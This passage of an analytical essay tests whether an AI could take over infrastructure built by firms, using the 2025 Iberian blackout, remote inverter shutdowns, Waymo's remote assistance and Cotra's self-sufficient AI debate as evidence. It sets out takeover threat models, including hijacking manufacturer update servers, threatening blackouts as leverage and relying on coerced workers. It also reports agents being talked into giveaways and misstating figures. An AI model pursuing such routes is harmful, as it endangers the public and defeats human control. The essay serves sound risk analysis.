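where z is a reading, h is the value that the estimate implies for it, σ is the typical error of that sensor, and the sum covers all the sensors. If the three sensors are equally good, the answer is 98.7 MW in, and 59.3 and 39.3 MW out (with a little rounding). If the second line had no sensor, the software could still work out its flow by subtraction. If neither line had one, it would know only what the two flows added up to. A cleverer program could make a better guess, perhaps from the weather, but it would still be guessing.

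Household meters are mainly used for billing. Red Eléctrica's *Impacto autoconsumo en operación del sistema* (2024) lists the meter readings it receives from people with their own solar panels separately from real-time SCADA data. Many modern meters also contain a switch that lets the distribution company cut off a home remotely. Cutting off a home that is using 3 kilowatts removes only that much demand from the grid. A high-voltage switch can disconnect a whole power station. One transformer near Granada was carrying 355 megawatts when it disconnected in April 2025, about as much as 118,000 such homes would use. Commands to individual homes affect the whole grid only if somebody can send a great many at once.

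Protection devices open some switches without a command from the control room, often within a fraction of a second of measuring a voltage or current that could damage equipment.

### Ninety seconds on 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 pm on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, set up an expert panel, which published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists 49 panel members, led by experts from two unaffected operators. The blackout was the first in Europe in which excessive voltage drove the collapse.

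Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, which tends to raise the voltage.

The day began sunny and ordinary, with Spain exporting up to 5 gigawatts (GW). Voltage became more variable from about nine o'clock, and soon after 10:30 it briefly came close to 435 kilovolts (kV) in part of the 400 kV network, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two bouts of oscillation. Spanish and French operators reduced exports, reconnected lines in southern Spain and changed the settings of a direct-current link to France. The oscillations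 died down, but these measures also reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage.

At 12:32 the voltage was still below 420 kV. The rest took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants in Spain cut output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants drop another 208 MW. Distribution networks start drawing about 317 MW more. |
| 12:32:57 | The transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of wind and solar power behind it. |
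| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. Automatic systems start cutting off customers. |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and then France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the system collapses. |

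Each disconnection made the next more likely because of how Spain's renewable plants handled reactive power. The rules required them to absorb it in a fixed ratio to the useful power they produced, whatever the voltage. At a ratio of 0.2, for example, a plant that cut its output by 500 MW would absorb 100 megavars less reactive power, even if the voltage was already rising. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing any.

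Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, that could have helped. About 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had disconnected some of the reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and didn't have time to reconnect them by hand. Software could read the rising voltage, but the reactors could be switched only as fast as people could decide to do it.

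The panel recommends making the reactors automatic, which would make the grid safer but would also give more control to any program that took over the control system. The second premise of the inheritance argument is that firms make the world operable because it is profitable, but grid operators also have safety reasons for doing it.

Automation did not help with the last stage. Spain's emergency system cuts demand in eight steps as the grid's frequency falls from 49.5 to 48 hertz, disconnecting first the pumps at hydroelectric plants and then customers. The system worked as intended, but its designers had built it for a shortage of power. *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), by Spain's energy regulator, CNMC, notes that cutting off customers may have raised the voltage further, because it left the lines even more lightly loaded.

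The parties disagree about who is to blame. Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections of power plants, and points out that the rules only require a grid to survive the failure of any one component. The final report did find that some plants' protection devices disconnected them at voltages they should have tolerated. At Granada, the transmission side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, well within limits, when a device on the lower-voltage side disconnected it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, puts more emphasis on how the grid was run. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and warns that rapid switching can outpace the software that shows operators the state of the grid. Each account favours whoever paid for it, and the panel's list of causes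 is consistent with both.

### What nobody was measuring

The 317 MW in the first row of the table illustrates the same problem as the junction with too few sensors. Red Eléctrica could measure how much power flowed into the distribution networks. That flow equals what customers use minus what their own solar panels produce, so it rises whether people switch on more appliances or their panels switch off. The factual report therefore leaves open which of the two happened.

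Better evidence came from two companies that make inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current into the alternating current a house uses. An inverter disconnects itself if the grid's voltage goes too high. The companies' data showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose, according to Power Magazine. So at least part of the 317 MW was probably lost solar power.

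Spain requires plants to send real-time data only if their capacity is 1 MW or more, far more than any house needs. Distribution companies had no actual output data for anything smaller, pv magazine reports. By December 2025, homes and businesses had about 8.7 GW of solar panels for their own use, according to Red Eléctrica (2025), which had to estimate part of the total. No separate meter measures the solar energy they consume themselves, so Red Eléctrica subtracts what they export from what they generate, and for some systems it estimates the generation too. The unexplained 317 MW was less than 4 percent of that 8.7 GW.

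This gap in coverage has lasted partly because closing it costs money. A 2017 European regulation let each country decide which plants must send data. Spain had a draft order ready for CNMC's comments in November 2019, but by March 2026 the government still had not put that part of the regulation into effect. CNMC suggests considering a lower threshold with cheaper equipment. The government has also proposed a representative panel of solar owners, and Red Eléctrica has built a platform that collects anonymised data from some owners' inverters. CNMC had reservations about forcing people and companies outside the electricity industry to report data, especially at their own expense.

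Investigators had trouble getting data even on large plants. On 28 May 2025 ENTSO-E's leaders wrote to Spain's energy minister that distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality (ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025)). Portugal and France supplied theirs on time. In October, a presentation of the factual report, ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), listed information still missing from Spanish companies.

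WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that owners of plants that had disconnected before the collapse had no fault records to hand over. The order of many events is uncertain because they happened so close together and the clocks on different recorders did not agree closely enough. The panel warned that its list of disconnections might be incomplete.

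Even with a legal mandate and about ten months, the panel could not fully reconstruct a minute and a half of events on the grid. An AI that took over Red Eléctrica's control room would have the same blind spots, and would have to run the grid in real time. It might fill some of them with records from distribution companies, plant owners and inverter makers, but these are separate organisations, and several did not readily share data even with an official inquiry. An AI that only wanted to cause a blackout would need much less information.

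### How people restored the grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, so after a complete blackout operators depend on neighbouring countries and on a few "black start" plants that can start by themselves. Spain used both. Hydroelectric plants began starting within the first hour, and the eastern link to France was live again at 13:35, according to a timeline from SEP, the Polish electricians' association. Portugal, whose only land neighbour had also lost power, began with a hydroelectric plant at Castelo do Bode and a gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro.

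Staff build an "island", a small separate grid, around each plant. They connect customers a few at a time, because the island will fail if demand gets too far ahead of supply. Then they join the islands together. Attempts to build islands failed in several parts of Spain, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators brought power in from neighbouring areas instead. Solar plants that nobody could control made some islands harder to keep stable.

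The first line from Spain to Portugal was re-energised at 18:36, and Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22. Spain's transmission grid was restored at about 04:00. By 07:00, 99.95 percent of Spanish demand was back, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

All this required companies to talk to each other a lot. The transmission operators' own voice systems kept working, but those of some distribution companies and power stations failed. CNMC also found problems with remote control in the distribution networks. Maersk's staff had working phones when they rebuilt the company's systems in 2017, but a blackout can cut off both phones and remote controls. The panel recommends giving operators and important power stations at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public networks.

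An AI that caused a blackout, or failed to prevent one, would therefore lose many of its ways to restore power. It would need people at dozens of sites to start machines and trust whoever was giving the instructions.

The restoration is also relevant to whether people could stop an AI by cutting its power. They can black out two countries and reconnect nearly everyone within a day if the equipment is undamaged and the staff know what to do. But many data centres have their own generators, so a blackout might affect hospital patients being cared for at home before it affected the AI.

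### The inverters that stopped in November 2024

Operators in Spain's control rooms could not see rooftop solar, but inverter makers could see some of it. Many inverters send data to their maker over the internet so that owners can check output on a phone and the maker can diagnose faults. The same connection often lets the maker change the inverter's software. A foreign company may therefore be able to monitor and control equipment that the local grid operator can neither monitor nor control.

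In mid-November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. According to BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, their screens showed a message that the inverter was not allowed in the United States, the United Kingdom or Pakistan, with the name of a company to contact. The cause seems to have been a sales agreement. Deye makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which had reportedly held exclusive rights to sell them in the United States since 2018, but other companies had been selling Deye-branded inverters there.

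Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled the inverters remotely. It said that each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and automatically displays the message if the check fails. Deye also said that its contracts with distributors ban US sales of products without the American safety certification UL, and that only a few inverters, all in the United States, had shown the message. Sol-Ark said it had no control over what Deye did and that none of its own inverters were affected.

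Owners elsewhere contradicted part of this. A German with a house in Costa Rica commented on BornCity that the inverter there had also shut down, and that the house had no power or water for 16 days until Deye supplied a code. BornCity collected other reports from Canada, Panama and Puerto Rico. The site interpreted Sol-Ark's statement to mean that Deye had shut the inverters down over the internet and that offline ones kept working. Utility Dive's summary of a Reuters investigation also describes the inverters as disabled from China.

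The available accounts don't settle whether somebody in China sent a command or the inverters followed a rule already in their software. The difference mattered little to the owners, because Deye had written the rule and only Deye could supply the code. The contracts were between Deye and its distributors, so homeowners lost their electricity under an agreement they had not signed. They could ask the seller or Deye for help, or buy a replacement from Sol-Ark, which offered them a discount until the end of the year. Two competitors, EG4 Electronics and Luxpowertek, issued a statement criticising "unauthorized inverter shutdowns" (EG4 Electronics (2024)). The complaint was fair, and it was also good publicity for them.

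A manufacturer can also switch devices off by accident. heise online's *Balcony power plants* reports that an automatic Deye update stopped some small solar systems from feeding in electricity. The update arrived even where owners had tried to prevent it by blocking an internet address.

Large solar farms tend to have better protection. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral, power companies usually install firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, but US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters that might bypass those firewalls. Reuters attributed the finding to two unnamed people and could not establish how many inverters the experts had examined. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so an inverter maker might not be free to refuse if the government wanted to use its access to the inverters.

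### Lithuania's law and Oslo's buses

Lithuania's parliament acted on this worry in November 2024, a few days before the Deye inverters stopped. Under its amended electricity law, manufacturers from countries that Lithuania considers a security threat, chiefly China, may not remotely access the control systems of solar farms, wind farms and batteries with a capacity above 100 kW. Owners can still buy Chinese equipment, but they must ensure that its manufacturer can't control it from abroad. The rules applied to new plants from May 2025, and existing plants had another year to comply.

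The law's threshold is a tenth of Spain's threshold for collecting real-time data, but still well above the 5 or 10 kW of a typical house. Most of the inverters that Deye's message disabled would have been too small for the law to cover. The law also sorts makers by country, which makes sense if the danger is a hostile government, but a misaligned AI could just as well be working for a maker in Germany or the United States.

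In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding county, took two electric buses into a disused mine, where the rock blocked outside signals, to examine how they communicated. It tested a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and this access extended to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the mobile network.

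Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused its access, and the tests did not show that anyone could drive a bus remotely. Yutong said that it follows the laws of the countries where its vehicles operate. The access came with the bus for maintenance, so Yutong did not need a law or court to grant it. Ruter also found that the bus was easy to disconnect, because its outside communication passed through one point. In response, Ruter planned stricter security requirements for future purchases, firewalls under local control, and a way to inspect updates before they reach a bus.

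Unlike the Lithuanian law, a firewall that the owner controls works the same way whichever country the maker is in, and whether the command comes from a government, a careless engineer or an AI. But judging whether an update is safe requires understanding it, and a transport company has fewer people who can do this than the maker has writing the software.

### One maker, many devices

Central access is the strongest evidence for the inheritance argument in these cases. At 5 kW each, about 63,000 home inverters would add up to the 317 MW that puzzled investigators in Spain. No intruder could switch off that many by hand in a minute, but a manufacturer with enough of them online might do it with a single update. An AI that ran the manufacturer's update service would gain the same ability.

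The rule that Red Eléctrica cited, that a grid must survive the loss of any one component, does not cover this risk well. Planners treat things such as a line, a transformer or a power station as components. Tens of thousands of inverters on different roofs look independent, though they may all depend on one company's server. A grid could therefore meet the rule as planners apply it and still not survive losing all of that company's inverters.

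An inverter maker's remote access is much more useful for disrupting a grid than for running one. The maker can't decide how much power a nuclear plant produces, close a transmission switch or restart a dead grid. In Spain, those controls belong to different companies, and distribution companies control another set of switches. An AI with one maker's access could threaten a blackout, which might be useful to it while it was still trying to gain control. Carrying out the threat would endanger its own electricity supply and give every owner a reason to disconnect their inverter from the internet.

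Divided ownership gives some protection, but the Iberian panel found that poor coordination between companies contributed to the collapse. It recommended more shared data, more automatic control and better visibility of small solar systems. These changes would help operators prevent blackouts, but they would also leave less for an AI to piece together. Operators can limit this trade-off by collecting readings through a system that can't send commands back. Red Eléctrica's proposed panel of solar owners might work this way, since estimating how much power rooftop solar produces doesn't require a way to switch it off.

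Dividing control of the grid among separate companies also protects it only if they do not all depend on the same software. If MIRI is right that competition drives firms towards whichever AI performs best, the transmission operator, the distribution companies and the inverter makers could end up using copies of one model. They would still have separate owners and passwords, but a fault in the model's goals could affect all of them at once.

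## Driverless taxis and the people who keep them running

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, but it employs people to answer the cars' requests for help and look after them. Every car runs the same driving software, so a situation the software can't handle can affect hundreds of cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and so many cars needed help that the staff couldn't keep up.

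### How a car reads a street

Before Waymo starts service in an area, it makes a detailed three-dimensional map of things that rarely move, such as lanes, kerbs, crossings, signs and traffic lights. A car finds its position by comparing what its sensors detect with this map. Cameras read signs and colours, radar measures how fast things are moving, and lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light. Software trained on a lot of driving then predicts what nearby people and vehicles will do and chooses a path.

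A Waymo needs less enveloping than Floridi's account suggests, because the city doesn't have to prepare its streets for it. The car can deal with a cyclist or a badly parked van that nobody has labelled. Its software still relies on painted lanes and traffic lights, which cities provided for human drivers.

Roadworks can make the map out of date overnight. The sensors may detect the cones, but the software still has to work out which lane they close. After Waymo cars drove through construction zones, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Such an order can take a fleet off a whole class of road, but it works because Waymo wants to keep its permits, and it would not physically stop a car whose software drove onto the freeway anyway.

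### Advice from a distance

When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it sends a request to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these workers don't watch the cars continuously. They answer a request, usually within seconds, and then wait for one from another car. Some requests only require checking whether a car is clean, while others require suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car can reject the advice, and Waymo told Senator Edward Markey that the car usually resolves the problem itself before an answer arrives. If the connection fails, the car should keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over.

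Remote workers can't steer a Waymo. The company has a tool that lets them move a stopped car forward at 2 miles per hour to get it out of a fast lane, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

An intruder who stole a Waymo worker's login therefore could not drive the cars, but might still give them false information. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Control of Waymo's software updates would be far more useful to an intruder, because an update can change how every car drives and what advice it accepts. Inverter makers have the same kind of central access.

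As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 remote workers on duty at any time, or about 43 cars per worker. Roughly half the workers were in the United States and half in the Philippines. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock requires at least 294 employees if each works 40 hours a week.

By October the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars, and Waymo planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 remote workers on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer per car as the software improves and the cars send fewer questions per mile. The plan may also slip. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* gives an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would require the fleet to double in about ten weeks.

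The ratio of cars to workers doesn't show how often the cars need help. Markey's office asked seven companies for that figure, and all refused. The staff numbers only set a rough upper limit on the rate. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could give about 1.4 million answers a week. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, so they could have received at most one answer every three miles or so. The true rate must be lower, since workers spend time waiting for requests, but it could be one answer every ten miles or every thousand.

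### Charging, cleaning and retrieving

Waymo says it has few remote workers compared with the people who look after the cars. Its reply to Markey lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards, and staff who prepare the cars for passengers. *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (King, 2026) describes the "fleet handlers" who clean up after passengers. In *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026), a contractor at the San Francisco depots says they have found something nastier than human faeces on a back seat.

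Waymo's February figures imply that each car drove about 190 miles a day. The electric Jaguars that then made up most of the fleet could not go much farther on a full battery, so a typical car needed to charge about once a day. An AI that took over the fleet and lost the depot staff would probably have few usable cars left by the second day, unless it found other people to plug them in.

Driverless taxis also need people when they run out of charge on the road. On 4 July 2026 more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* reports that some taxis used up their batteries and stopped in the middle of the road.

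### The San Francisco power cut

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's Public Utilities Commission that traffic lights began to fail at around noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. It said it had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that a car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it could go, and wait for the answer.

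At about 5 pm these requests rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars stopped at dark junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its taxi service and told the cars to park or return to their depots. It had already begun recalling some cars at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power.

Long waits build up when requests arrive even slightly faster than workers can answer them. Suppose 70 workers take 30 seconds over each request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 arrive each minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach a worker. These rates are invented, but the real queue would have grown in the same way. A waiting car also holds up the traffic behind it, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that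 some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. By the commission's definition, they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, so people had to retrieve a car after at most 63 stops. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

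The filing mentions only two cases in which emergency crews had to move a Waymo themselves, and does not speculate about the crews' experience. But after a city hearing, the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three Waymos had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo apologised at the hearing, and said the surge of requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews.

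Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service earlier. He said it did not look like a software failure in the cars. But their software had triggered the requests for help, so the two explanations overlap.

A sudden rise in the cars' questions about dark traffic signals now alerts Waymo staff, so they can respond sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and decided that they no longer suited the fleet's size.

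Asking people less often makes sense if the cars are usually right, and it probably would have prevented much of the jam, but it also removes a chance for a person to say no. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce human oversight. Here, congestion was enough to reduce it, because a check that worked for a few hundred cars was delaying a few thousand.

### Amazon's cashierless shops

Amazon opened a shop without checkouts in Seattle in 2018. Cameras and shelf sensors tracked what customers picked up, and the system, called Just Walk Out, charged them after they left. The technology news site The Information reported in 2024 that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with Amazon's target of 50.

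Amazon said this was inaccurate, and that the reviewers mainly labelled video to train the system and checked the bill for only a small minority of purchases. The kind of work they did matters more than the exact share of purchases they checked. The shop can open without people to label old video, though its software may stop improving. But it can't charge its customers properly without reviewers if they have to settle most of the bills. Waymo's cars likewise seem to need their remote workers only some of the time, but neither company has published enough data for outsiders to check.

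Amazon began removing Just Walk Out from its large grocery shops in 2024. In January 2026 it announced that it would close all its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, though it kept selling the technology to other businesses, such as sports stadiums. The closures may have had other causes, so they don't prove that the reviewers cost too much.

### AI without people

AI systems depend on far more people than a taxi fleet does, including those who build power stations, mine quartz and repair the machines that make chips. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposes a milestone for the end of this dependence. The milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which means AI systems, together with all the chips, factories, power stations and robots supporting them, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human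 suddenly died.

To avoid shutting down, such a population would have to maintain and eventually replace everything it runs on. To grow, it would also have to turn quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power plants. Cotra thinks this might be possible within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

She chose the milestone partly because it relates to takeover. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. She adds that an AI might take and keep control of the world while still needing people for physical work, so its dependence on people is no reason to delay safety measures.

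To reach the milestone, companies would have to install clever software throughout the supply chain as well as develop it. Cotra expects them to do so quickly. AI companies already automate as much of their own research as they can, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready. This applies premise 2 of the inheritance argument, that firms build because it pays, to the AI industry itself.

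Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, later divided the path into stages. An industry reaches "adequacy" when it could still produce something without any people. Farming hasn't reached it, because today's tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. At "parity", losing the AIs would do more harm than losing the people, and at "supremacy", output would rise if the people left.

Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who rejected the takeover story in Understanding AI, debated the forecast with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in 2026. Their estimates were decades apart. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI would never become self-sufficient.

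Lee's main reason is that physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years earlier, he had written about Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. He also recalled that Waymo's software handled 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long the remaining cases would take. He expects that producing 100 million or a billion humanoid robots will take another 10 to 20 years after somebody has one with all the abilities it needs.

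Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing is fairly predictable once such a trend starts. Even then, ten years would be a tight schedule for replacing tens of millions of workers. If factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year, they will have made about 20 million in total ten years from now. That might be enough, but only if the robots worked long hours and rarely broke.

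### Restarting a chip factory

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit.

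Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable. Cotra also argued that AI might become good enough at learning that it could teach itself the job by reading the textbooks and experimenting, though it would do the job badly at first.

Lee doubted that replacing the staff would be profitable. It would save their salaries, but he wasn't sure it would make the factories much faster, and he assumed that most routine jobs there were already automated. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply. The interviewer, Clara Collier, added that a shortage of trained workers hampers American attempts to build chip factories. Lee accepted that more factories would be profitable, but thought the hard part might be transferring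 the Taiwanese experts' knowledge, which he doubts AI can easily learn.

Collier then asked about the thousands of parts and materials that go into a chip factory, since nobody has much reason to train an AI on each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these. She compared such robots to language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training.

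Her first reply applies only where someone has recorded the work, and recording it takes time and the cooperation of the staff or their employer. The second needs no records, but experiments in a chip factory are slow. An advanced chip spends around three months in the factory, so an AI might not discover some mistakes until months later. It would have to keep its existing chips running in the meantime.

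### Hands, repairs and brains

Thousands of humanoid robots already exist, but neither Cotra nor Lee thinks they are very useful yet. Lee blames the robots' bodies. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, and a cut finger heals. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. If a motor in the elbow wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will make money from it.

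He relied partly on *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by Rodney Brooks. Brooks has built robots for decades, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with humanoids. Brooks points out that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

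Brooks also objects to companies training humanoids largely on videos of people's hands. A video records movement but not touch or force. This is good enough for folding towels, where a robot only has to open and close its hand and can be off by a centimetre or more, but it is much less useful for hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Speech recognition software benefited from earlier work by telephone engineers, who had found out which parts of the sound a listener needs, but nobody has done the equivalent for touch.

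Cotra thinks the main limit on robots is more likely to be cognitive, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without a redesign. She still wants to know whether $100 million could buy a great robot hand, and whether good hands are rare because engineers can't make them or because nobody would profit from them yet.

Brooks's evidence supports both views. Weak fingers are a hardware problem, but missing touch data is a training problem, and better learning methods might need less of that data. Some robots, such as Amazon's stowing robot, manage without fingers. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs, which Floridi calls enveloping.

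Lee expects most automation to come from specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, with a person nearby to bring parts and fix breakdowns. These machines might do 95 to 99 percent of the work and still be useless without that person. He would change his mind if the number of humanoid robots rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre. Cotra also considers the possibility that very capable AI designs tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Repairing robot joints would then matter much less, but she and Lee disagree about how soon AI could invent such machines.

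### Cameras and earpieces

Cotra also asked about a weaker milestone, in which a thousand people with no special training keep an AI population going. They wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI tells them what to do. Amazon's pickers already follow lights on shelves, and AI agents have begun to hire people for odd jobs. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society like this a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

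Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people, not a thousand. Cotra said she was imagining millions of robots as well, with people doing only the leftover tasks. Lee still disagreed, because the leftover tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile produces something the AI needs, somebody has to be there for the 1 percent of the work that the machines can't do. The same is true of loggers and the people who crawl under buildings to connect cables.

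Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute this. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. An AI that needs tens of millions of workers depends on most of society continuing to function, and many of those workers could stop it by refusing to work. If it needed only a few thousand, it might get by with people who had joined it willingly or whom it had coerced.

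The number of these people matters, but so does how easily an AI could replace them. Most adults could learn to plug in a taxi in a few minutes, but if Lee is right, even a clever engineer from another industry couldn't take over a machine in a Taiwanese chip factory. An AI would depend less on particular experts if it could talk a stranger through their work over an earpiece, but it would first have to know what to tell the stranger.

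## AI agents that run shops

In April 2026 a boutique in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm opened with AI managers and human staff. The arrangement is close to the one Cotra imagines, except that the managers send messages instead of speaking through earpieces. Each manager is an agent, a language model that can use software tools and keep working on a long task without a person directing every step. Andon Labs, the start-up behind both shops, makes money by testing what AI models can do in practice. Its agents work mostly with software and services that other companies built for people, so the shops test the third premise of the inheritance argument, that others can use what a firm builds.

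### A fridge in Anthropic's office

Both shops grew out of Project Vend, an experiment that Andon Labs and the AI company Anthropic ran in 2025. In the first phase, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff called Claudius, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for paying. Willison quotes Claudius's instructions in *Project Vend*. They told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

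Claudius could search the web, set prices, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It also had an email tool for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical work, but according to Anthropic the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs staff played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and restocked the shelves in person. The first phase was therefore a better test of the model's decisions than of its ability to deal with outside companies.

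Claudius lost money, most sharply when it bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office, and priced them below what it had paid. Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius to run an office shop, but thought better tools and models could fix many of the failures.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius gained a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and payment links so it could charge customers before ordering. Its inventory list now always showed what each item had cost. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared.

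The figures can't show how much of this improvement came from the newer models, because the tools and instructions also changed and customers had grown tired of pressing for discounts. According to Anthropic, one of the most useful changes was a rule that made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Prices rose and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined, but this change was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it gave a $15,000 sales target and the sales so far but got the difference between them wrong by $64. Anthropic points out that Cash and Claudius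 were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. An electricity company that used one copy of a model to supervise another might have the same problem.

Anthropic also lent Claudius to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* adds that the giveaways included a PlayStation. An AI that people can so easily talk into giving away its property would have trouble keeping a factory that they wanted back.

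### A boutique and a café

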